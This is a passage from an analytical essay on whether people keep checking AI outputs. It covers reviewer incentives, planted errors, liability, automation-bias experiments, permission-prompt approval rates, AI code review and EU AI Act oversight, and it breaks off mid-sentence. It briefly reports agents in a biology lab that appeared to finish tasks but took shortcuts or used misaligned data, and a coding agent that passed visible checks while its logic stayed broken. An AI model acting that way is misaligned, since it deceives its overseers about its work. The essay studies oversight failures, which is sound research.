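A little more effort adds R·p to her expected pay and e to her cost, so she stops where the two are equal, at e = R·p. To keep her effort at 0.5, the employer has to set R = 0.5/p.

| AI error rate | Reward per right answer | Average pay per task | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 999,500 |

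Her effort costs her only 0.125 per task in every row. Her pay is so high because most of it rewards the AI's accuracy. At an error rate of 1%, a worker who does nothing still earns 49.50 per task, and an effort of 0.5 adds only 0.25. Each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten, the cost of each caught error rises about a hundredfold, because the employer pays ten times as much per task and catches a tenth as many errors.

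Yin and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort is at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on the effort. They also prove that under any pay rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed grows without limit as p approaches zero. Such rules include bonuses for high overall accuracy, pay for agreeing with colleagues, and ordinary spot checks. Random spot checks don't solve the problem because most of the sampled answers are right whether or not the worker looked at them.

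The general result is mild for the more complicated pay rules, where the proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/p if the worker values money in proportion to its amount. When the error rate p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples.

The proof also assumes that a single pay rule, covering a fixed number of tasks, must work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can pay much less by judging workers over longer periods. Suppose the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, and the employer pays a worker a bonus of 824 if she gets all 1,000 tasks in a period right. She then chooses an effort of 0.5, and her average pay is about 0.5 per task instead of 500.

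Under this arrangement, the worker loses the bonus about 39% of the time even when she puts in the agreed effort. The employer also has to find out whether all 1,000 answers were right, which requires either a lot of independent checking or errors that become obvious without it. So the paradox is about cost and information, and employers can reduce it when errors eventually become apparent.

A Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summary of Bastani and Cachon's research lists three ways a rational company might respond. It might limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. With an AI that errs 10% of the time, vigilance costs 4.75 per task, so a company that needs a human check might prefer that AI to one whose errors are rarer but almost never caught.

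The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, and the threshold rule shows why. Suppose a tenth of the billing agent's changes involve discounts, and it gets 5% of those wrong but only 0.1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.59%, just below the company's threshold, so checking everything would waste money. But a $5 check on a discount change saves $40 on average. Reviewers who know where the agent is weak can check only the discount changes and find about 85% of the errors that checking everything would find. This works only while the agent's weaknesses stay where the reviewers expect them.

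### Seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose a way to make checking worthwhile however rarely the AI is wrong. The employer mixes in seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong outputs with known right answers, and pays the worker a bonus for each one she corrects. She doesn't know which tasks contain them, so she has a reason to check every task.

In the simple case above, her effort equals the seeding rate multiplied by the bonus. If 5% of tasks contain a seeded error and the bonus is 10, her effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, whatever p is. The employer pays an average of 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task in bonuses, plus basic pay and the cost of preparing the errors. At an AI error rate of 1%, paying for accuracy would cost 49.75.

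The researchers tested the method on survey and protein data. They estimated that it would cut the budget needed for a given level of statistical precision by about 80% for the survey data and 70% for the protein data. But the workers in these tests were simulated and responded to incentives much as the theory assumes. In one variation, they put in only a quarter to three quarters of the predicted effort, and the method still did better than the alternatives. These tests cannot show how real people would respond.

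One danger is that reviewers learn to recognise the planted errors. A reviewer's effort on a task depends on how likely she thinks it is to contain one. If she can partly tell the tasks apart and puts that chance at 4% for an ordinary task, her effort on it falls to 0.4. At 1% it falls to 0.1. If she can always tell, she puts no effort into ordinary tasks, but the company still sees an excellent record on planted errors.

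The planted errors may also differ from real ones. An employer can create them by altering good AI outputs, but changing a digit in a refund is a different kind of mistake from misunderstanding the discount rule. Reviewers might get good at spotting changed digits without ever opening the customer's contract. Yin and colleagues reply that the mismatch matters less when finding any error takes the same work, as in proofreading, where the reader has to go through the whole text anyway. That seems right for proofreading, but much less so for code, where different errors require different tests.

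The alternative is to plant mistakes that the AI really made and people corrected. Because these are real errors, they are hard to recognise as planted. But the company can reuse only the mistakes that somebody caught, and it most needs its reviewers to learn to find the ones that nobody noticed. Old mistakes may also become less typical each time the developer updates the model.

The payment rule also needs to discourage workers from changing correct answers. In the model, a worker either finds an error or accepts the AI's answer. But on yes/no questions, a real worker could reverse every answer the AI gives. She would correct every seeded error without effort and collect every bonus, but she would also make the correct answers wrong. The employer therefore has to test her on some outputs known to be correct and penalise her for changing them. It must also remove any seeded errors she misses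 before the work reaches a customer.

### Liability

The pay theorems assume that the worker's pay can't fall below zero, and fines would change the result. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time and the worker has to pay 500 for every error she lets through, she again chooses an effort of 0.5, and the fines cost her only 0.25 per task on average. But a single fine is 4,000 times the cost of her effort on one task. Few employees would accept such terms, and many couldn't pay the fine.

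Legal liability works much like a fine, and it can fall on companies, which are usually better able to pay. In the threshold rule, it determines how much of L each party bears. If customers absorb half of the $1,000 loss from each billing error, the company's threshold is 1.25%. If the law makes the company bear the whole loss, its threshold falls to 0.625%, and it has reason to keep checking as the AI improves, until the error rate falls below that level. The reviewer's threshold doesn't change unless the company also changes her share of the loss.

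*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Oytana and Obidzinski, 2025) models how to divide liability between the user of an AI and its manufacturer. If users judge the AI's accuracy correctly, the best rule is to make them fully liable. Users then put in the right amount of effort, and the manufacturer invests the right amount in accuracy because users will pay less for an AI that exposes them to more damage.

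This fails when users overestimate the AI's accuracy. Someone who believes the error rate is 0.5% when it is really 2% will skip the $5 check even if she bears the whole $1,000 loss. The manufacturer can also profit from her misplaced confidence. Oytana and Obidzinski find that moving some liability to the manufacturer can then bring its investment in accuracy closer to the right level and, under certain conditions, lead users to put in more effort. But users in their model put that effort into working out what is at stake in a decision, such as whether a patient would benefit from treatment if the AI's diagnosis is right, and not into checking the diagnosis. The result therefore applies only indirectly to verification.

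Liability law for AI is still unsettled. In October 2024 the European Union revised its Product Liability Directive to include software, but in February 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. In medicine, liability can even discourage doctors from acting on their own checks. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. If courts come to treat rejecting a correct recommendation as the worse mistake, a doctor whose own examination contradicts the AI will have a legal reason to follow the AI.

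## Automation bias in experiments

Weak incentives can lead a rational reviewer to skip a check. Premise 3 is that people check even less than their incentives would justify. The usual explanation is automation bias, which takes two forms. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a reviewer approves a miscalculated refund. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an AI screens refund claims for fraud and nobody looks at the ones it passes.

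Accepting an AI's wrong answer does not prove automation bias. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions and an AI is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the AI is right about 69% of the time. If the reviewer can't investigate further, her best policy is to follow the AI in every disagreement, even though she will then accept all of its errors. If the AI were right only 70% of the time overall, it would be right in about 37% of disagreements, and she would do better to keep her own answers.

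People show automation bias when they rely on a system more than its known reliability justifies. An experiment can test for this bias only if participants have good grounds for judging how reliable the system is, and many experiments give them none.

### Origins in aviation

Psychologists studying cockpit automation described automation bias in the 1990s. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students who steered simulated flights while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that told them when to respond. When the aid failed to flag six events, these students missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey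 reviewed this research, which by then included studies of process control, and concluded that experts make such errors too.

The experiment comes close to a clean test, because the researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong and the instruments were always right, so no view of the aid's reliability could justify following it against the instruments. The students also underrated the aid, putting its reliability at about 82% when it was 94%. They may not have looked at the gauges, since steering demanded most of their attention and mistakes had no consequences for them. Even with these errors, students with the aid handled 88.7 out of 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for students without it.

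### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors who have studied AI still follow its mistakes. The study recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources.

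The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive correct AI recommendations. The other half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Three physicians who did not know who was in which group then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

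| | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The gap in scores is unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points. The averages understate the effect of a planted error because half of the cases contained none. If the second group did as well as the first on its three unaltered cases, it gave the right first-choice diagnosis on only about 62% of the altered ones, or about 54% using the adjusted gap. The effect was probably larger still for physicians who read the wrong advice.

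Qazi and colleagues conclude that the AI's wrong recommendations induced automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who receives a mislabelled blood test will also make a worse diagnosis, but nobody would call her biased for trusting the laboratory. The physicians had no reason to expect errors in half of the cases, so they may have been reasonable to give the AI's answer a lot of weight.

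The comparison group makes the result even harder to interpret. It received correct AI advice, so the trial has no arm without AI, and the gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from correct advice. If physicians working alone would have diagnosed 62% of the three altered cases correctly, then the wrong advice did not make first-choice diagnoses less accurate, and the whole gap reflects the help from correct advice.

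A trial that could separate these explanations would need at least four groups working on the same cases: one with no advice, one with right advice, one with wrong advice from an AI, and one with the same wrong advice under a human colleague's name. The researchers would tell the advised groups how often their adviser had been right before. Comparing the groups given wrong advice with the group given none would measure the harm. Comparing the AI group with the colleague group would show whether people trust a machine more than a person with the same record. The researchers would test whether people trust either adviser too much by comparing how often they followed the advice with how often the stated record justified following it.

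### The same advice from a person

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, carried out part of this design in a military setting. They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task three years earlier. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and could change their answer.

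Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made little difference. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% of rounds with human advice. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. This supports the view that people respond to a wrong AI much as they respond to any wrong adviser. But a reviewer who accepts an AI's error still lets it through, which harms oversight just as much even if she would have accepted the same error from a colleague.

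The description of the adviser's testing affected the cadets. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. People without automation bias should adjust to an adviser's known record, as the cadets did. But a general description of the adviser doesn't show which of its answers are wrong, so a warning that makes people reject more wrong advice will probably make them reject more right advice too.

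In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer from the picture, cadets followed the AI's wrong advice less often than the public did. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and familiarity with AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Their headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they also include rounds where the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, but the comparison was not randomized, and the cadets may differ from the public in other ways.

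Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% may well be too high, because the cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, nearly every easy round in which they received AI advice. It therefore appears to include many rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change.

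Rejecting good advice can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

### When the outcomes contradict the AI

People who trust an AI too much at first might correct themselves once they see results. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this on 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless, because patients in both groups responded identically.

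| | Drug works (105 physicians) | Drug does nothing (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Patients given the drug, high / low sensitivity | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug out of 100, high / low sensitivity | 69.5 / 51 | 67.6 / 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

After seeing all 60 patients, the physicians still rated the drug about 20 points more effective for patients labeled "high", even though they had fairly strong evidence against the labels. In the first experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to 17 "low" patients and saw about 12 recover. That result was about 26 times more likely at the true recovery rate of 70% than it would have been if "low" had meant a rate of 40%.

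Following the labels also deprived the physicians of evidence they needed to judge whether the labels were informative. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high" patients, and the remaining three or so were too few to show how much the drug helped that group.

Some of the physicians' mistakes had little to do with AI. In both experiments, their ratings for "high" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many may have rated how often patients got better without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway, an old error in judging medicines. The same researchers had earlier found similar results among internet users who were not told the labels came from an AI. Neither new experiment included a group that saw no labels.

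Vinas and colleagues concede that some of the deference may have been reasonable. Doctors learn to follow established classifications, and these doctors knew nothing about the disease or whether anyone had validated the AI. This is a good defence of how they treated the first few patients but a weaker one of their final ratings, because by then they had seen 60 outcomes themselves.

In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels any more closely than the other physicians did. This is another reason to be cautious about the surveys in which programmers report being strict with AI-written code.

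### Puzzles with and without AI

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) included the comparison that the diagnosis trial lacked. Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A third of the participants worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others.

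People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the AI got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, so wrong advice made them less accurate than having no AI. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8% of the time. Many of them probably asked because they were stuck, so they probably abandoned a right answer less often than that. Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

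Although the AI's advice was wrong half the time, people with access to it got about 51% of the puzzles right, more than people working alone. If they had behaved the same way at other error rates, the AI would have had to be wrong on about 64% of puzzles before access to it lowered their accuracy. Following it was therefore a better policy than it appears from the 79.8% figure.

A later experiment by Shaw and Nave, with 450 people, gives stronger evidence of excessive trust. About half of the participants earned money for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%). Unlike a general warning, payment and feedback together helped people tell good advice from bad.

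Participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers when they consulted the AI, despite receiving feedback that could have shown them how unreliable it was. The same people received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. Employers can rarely give reviewers such immediate feedback, because a company that already knew whether each answer was right wouldn't need anyone to review it. The exception is errors the company planted itself.

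### Experts on familiar work

Evidence of automation bias is weaker among experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three others that combined experts with realistic tasks found much weaker evidence than the rest. Several of the studies that found bias had recruited online workers for tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, so their results may reflect weak incentives more than bias.

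The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* moved their estimates towards the AI's, but they often resisted it when it contradicted their first assessment, whether or not it was right. In about 7% of cases, they made errors that they would have been unlikely to make without the AI, which the researchers called automation bias "in its purest form". Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent. Overall, the AI improved the pathologists' performance.

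However, expertise does not always protect people from automation bias. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This experiment also had no arm without AI, so it can't show how many of the difficult mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly alone.

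A scoping review of medical studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found the same substantial drop in performance when AI advice was wrong. More experienced clinicians tended to trust AI less, which is sensible if they have less to gain from it. But clinicians often could not tell which recommendations to reject, so a doctor with the right amount of trust in an AI overall can still trust it on the wrong cases.

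The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when correcting took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The effect of extra work fits premise 2 as well as premise 3.

Most of these experiments measure errors of commission, and less is known about what people miss when an AI gives no output. One proposed remedy for bad advice is to have the AI withhold predictions when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm overall among clinicians but increased false negatives, in which they missed a real problem. The clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as reassurance.

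Premise 3 is therefore too general. Some people ignore good advice, and some of the deference in these experiments was reasonable. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that people often miss AI errors they could have caught, especially when experience has led them to trust the AI and checking takes effort. This problem may grow as AI improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

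### How many errors a reviewer catches

The billing examples assumed that a check catches 80% of errors (d = 0.8). The experiments suggest that people who see an AI's wrong answer often catch far fewer.

| Reviewers | Share of AI errors they avoided |
|---|---|
| Students given wrong flight instructions | 35% |
| Radiologists given wrong mammogram ratings | 20–46%, rising with experience |
| Physicians given planted diagnostic errors | about 54–62% (estimated from the averages) |
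| People who consulted a wrong AI on a puzzle | 20%, or 42% with pay and feedback |

The figure for the British breast-screening readers mentioned earlier also falls within this range. They found far more of the same cancers without AI, so hard cases alone do not explain the low figure.

These percentages don't directly estimate d for a working company. They combine people who checked and missed the error with people who never checked, and only the first group shows how good a check is. The researchers also chose plausible errors and made them common. Reviewers who meet an error once in several hundred cases may be less alert than people who meet one in every two or three. But a professional has more to lose from a mistake than a student in an experiment. A company that counts every approval as a check should still expect its effective d to be well below 80% unless it has measured otherwise.

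Overestimating d also makes the AI look better than it is. Suppose the billing company's agent makes errors in 2% of changes, and reviewers look at 500 changes in a month, containing about ten errors. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they find six, and a company that assumes d = 0.8 will calculate an error rate of 6/(500 × 0.8) = 1.5%. If they catch only 20%, they find two, and the calculated rate falls to 0.5%. Because this is below its 0.625% threshold, the company would wrongly conclude that the agent is good enough to go unchecked.

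## Telling real checking from routine approval

A company that has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch usually still knows how many outputs they approve, because its software logs every decision. But the approval rate is poor evidence of checking. Suppose each reviewer receives 1,000 AI outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A perfect checker approves 980 of them, and someone who never looks approves all 1,000. A reviewer who rejects 20 at random also approves 980, the same number as the perfect checker.

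| Reviewer | Approval rate | Wrong outputs she rejects (of 20) | Right outputs she rejects (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 98% | 20 | 0 |
| Careful but fallible | 98% | 12 | 8 |
| Rejects at random | 98% | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| Never looks | 100% | 0 | 0 |

If d is the share of wrong outputs a reviewer rejects and f is the share of right ones she rejects by mistake, then

approval rate = 1 − p·d − (1 − p)·f

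The company sees only the approval rate, which depends on three unknowns. A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. If approvals rise from 98% to 99%, the AI may have halved its error rate, or a reviewer who used to catch every error may now be missing half of them.

Comparing d with f separates real checking from routine approval. A reviewer who ignores whether outputs are right will reject wrong and right ones at the same rate, so her d equals f. The careful reviewer in the table rejects 60% of wrong outputs (d) and 0.8% of right ones (f). A high d alone doesn't show real checking, since someone who rejects everything also catches every error. The company can estimate f by re-examining rejections, which are few. To estimate d, it needs known errors, which it can get by planting them or by having someone fully recheck a sample of approved outputs.

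Review time is a weaker clue. Someone who approves a 400-line change in five seconds has not read it, but someone who leaves it open for an hour may not have read it either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining review time together with rejection rates and reasons for rejection, and warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that overloaded reviewers keep up their usual pace by approving in batches or by judging submitters on their reputation. Judging by reputation produces a plausible mix of approvals and rejections, but the rejected outputs may not be the ones with errors.

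All this supports the warning by Ding and colleagues that a log of accept and reject decisions cannot reveal rubber-stamping. They add that a diligent reviewer can fail by looking in the wrong place. They describe an experiment by Wang and Wang in which a coding agent received human feedback based only on what its programs visibly did and never fully completed a task. The bugs were in the code's logic, which the reviewers could not see.

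### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, a coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex. But most of the commands are probably safe, and perfectly careful users would also approve 97% if 3% of commands deserved refusal. Users do reject 39% of the agent's plans, but a rejection may only mean that the user wanted something else.

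Anthropic also measured a catch rate by having 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all requests. If the testers' overall refusal rate was similar, they were hardly distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones by the end of a long session.

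The testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own projects, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if people working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

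The testers would also have added little to the automated check. It let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers refused only six of those (5%), compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. So the testers did worst on the commands where a second judgment would have been most useful.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking for permission, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests bypassed altogether. Users were clearly moving away from approving each step, but it is less clear that they were verifying less, because approving a request without reading it doesn't verify anything.

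Experienced users may monitor an agent and step in when needed instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring.

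The rise in automatic approval is well established, but the evidence that experienced users intervene more selectively is thin. Selective intervention means stopping the agent when it is going wrong, but the data measure only how often users stopped it. Among 500,000 interruptions by users in general, 32% supplied missing context or corrections. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some because the user already had enough help. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that its default settings push newcomers towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

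Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, has a similar weakness. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice's, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. But a model rated users' expertise partly by what they asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it. People who checked well were therefore more likely to be rated as experts, so the study can't show that expertise makes people check better.

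Better evidence shows that users in general concentrate on some decisions and leave others to the agent. In the same study, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, which fits the gap between rejected plans and rejected commands. Focusing on the plan is sensible if the serious mistakes are there, but it offers little protection against an agent that plans a refund fix well and then misapplies the discount rule.

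### Reviewing AI-written code

Code review leaves a fuller record than permission requests, because reviewers often write down what they found. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their first reviews to their last. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall.

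Yu and colleagues favour habituation, arguing that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. This argument is weak because, as the threshold rule for checking implies, someone with good reason to trust an agent has less reason to inspect its work. A reviewer who finds fewer faults also has fewer comments to write, even if she reads every line. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure whether the agents' code improved. If it did, reviewers doing their job well could have produced the same figures.

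The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because queues grew longer and not because reviewers read more slowly. A later study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found a similar rise in approvals and a larger change in the style of reviewers' comments than chance would explain. The change in style doesn't show that reviewers caught fewer errors.

Other data, however, show human review of AI-written code becoming more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked at AI-written pull requests that projects had merged into their code. In mid-2025, more than half had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the 14% typical of human-written ones. This is compatible with the rise in approvals, because more pull requests can get a human reviewer while regular reviewers become easier to satisfy.

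However, the answer depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of the AI-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The equivalent figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. She can verify the code, but she also wrote the agent's instructions, so if they misstate the discount rule, she may well review the result with the same mistaken rule in mind.

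Reviewers also write far fewer comments per line of code than they did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* compared pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI in early 2024 and in mid-2026. Comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for code with traces of AI use, and to 46% for code without them. People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI use, as they had in 2024, and the rate for those with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. Tracking only the share of pull requests reviewed would therefore have missed most of the change.

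Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. With nearly three times as much code and a little under half as many comments per line, reviewers are, by a rough calculation, writing somewhat more comments in total than before. They seem to be spreading a similar amount of attention over much more code. Comments per line also fell for code without traces of AI, so growing volume may explain more of the decline than trust in AI does, although some of that code probably had AI help that left no trace.

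*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that people checked more closely or that the code was worse. Surveys of developers' checking habits, such as Sonar's, rely on self-reports and can't show a trend unless repeated.

People are therefore approving fewer of an agent's individual steps and commenting less on each line of code, but they have not stopped reviewing the code that projects merge. None of the studies of working reviewers established which outputs were wrong, so we don't know whether people now catch a smaller share of errors in real work.

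### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14* page, current to July 2026). Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. High-risk uses include hiring, education and credit assessment, so a coding agent that works on a billing system would normally fall outside the rule.

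These obligations do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed their start for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies.

The AI Act's duty concerning automation bias is unusual because it brings a psychological concept into law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss how difficult this duty will be to enforce and argue that the Act's focus on providers does too little about causes in a system's design and the setting where people use it. For example, a provider can warn a hospital's doctors about automation bias, but the hospital decides how many scans each doctor has to read in an hour.

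Approval records alone could hardly show compliance with Article 14, which concerns what overseers are able to do. A list of approvals looks the same whether or not the overseers could have recognised an error. A record of overrides is better evidence because it shows that someone had the power to overrule the system, but it doesn't show that they did so in the right cases. *Comprehension Audits* points out that the Act also doesn't specify how much an overseer has to understand.

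Passi and Singh give a fuller list of what a company would have to demonstrate in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society. They argue that effective oversight requires adequate knowledge of a system's abilities and limits, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour and timely intervention when it fails. An approval button provides only a chance to intervene, and Passi and Singh call the oversight nominal if the person pressing it lacks the other three.

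Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows why. Agents there sometimes appeared to complete a scientific task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Someone who saw only the finished result could have approved it in good faith. Passi and Singh do not estimate how often this happens. The laboratory was testing agents, so its scientists were probably looking harder than most users would. Passi and Singh also warn that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent and failures become harder to notice.

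Article 14 comes close to requiring an independent check in one case. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition in a public place, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Two names in a log would show that two people confirmed the match, but not that the second decided before seeing the first person's answer. Even if they never spoke, both would have started from the system's suggested match, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two people who hadn't seen it.

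## Why nobody pays for information that prices already reveal

Premise 4 holds that when people stop checking, nobody replaces the checks they dropped. One objection is that information gains value as it becomes scarce. If everyone else has stopped looking, the one person who still looks may learn something valuable that nobody else knows. Economists have studied this effect most closely in financial markets, where people can profit directly from knowing what others do not.

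*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) presents the best-known model. It responds to the efficient markets hypothesis, which holds that a share's price fully reflects all available information. If that were true, nobody could profit from gathering information, so nobody would pay to gather it, and it would never reach the price. In their model, prices reveal only part of what informed traders know, and the rest stays hidden long enough to reward the people who paid for it.

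### A share, a fact and a price

Traders in the model choose between a safe asset, such as cash, and a risky one. Suppose the risky asset is a share in a small airline, and its value a year from now will be

u = θ + ε

A trader can learn the first part, θ, in advance by paying a cost c. In this example, θ depends on the airline's bookings for next summer, and the bookings data cost $100. The second part, ε, covers things nobody can learn in advance, such as storms and strikes. Each part has a standard deviation of $10, so each typically moves the share's value by about $10 up or down.

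The traders all start out alike, but some pay for the bookings data and the others only watch the share price. The price-watchers have seen enough past prices and outcomes to know how the two are related, so when the price rises, they suspect that the traders who bought the data have seen good bookings.

The watchers can't be sure, because the number of shares for sale also varies at random. A pension fund might sell its shares because it needs cash, which lowers the price even if bookings are excellent. The watchers see the price but not the supply, so they can't tell whether bookings or supply moved it. Economists call this random variation noise.

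A trader who knows θ buys more shares the further the price P is below it:

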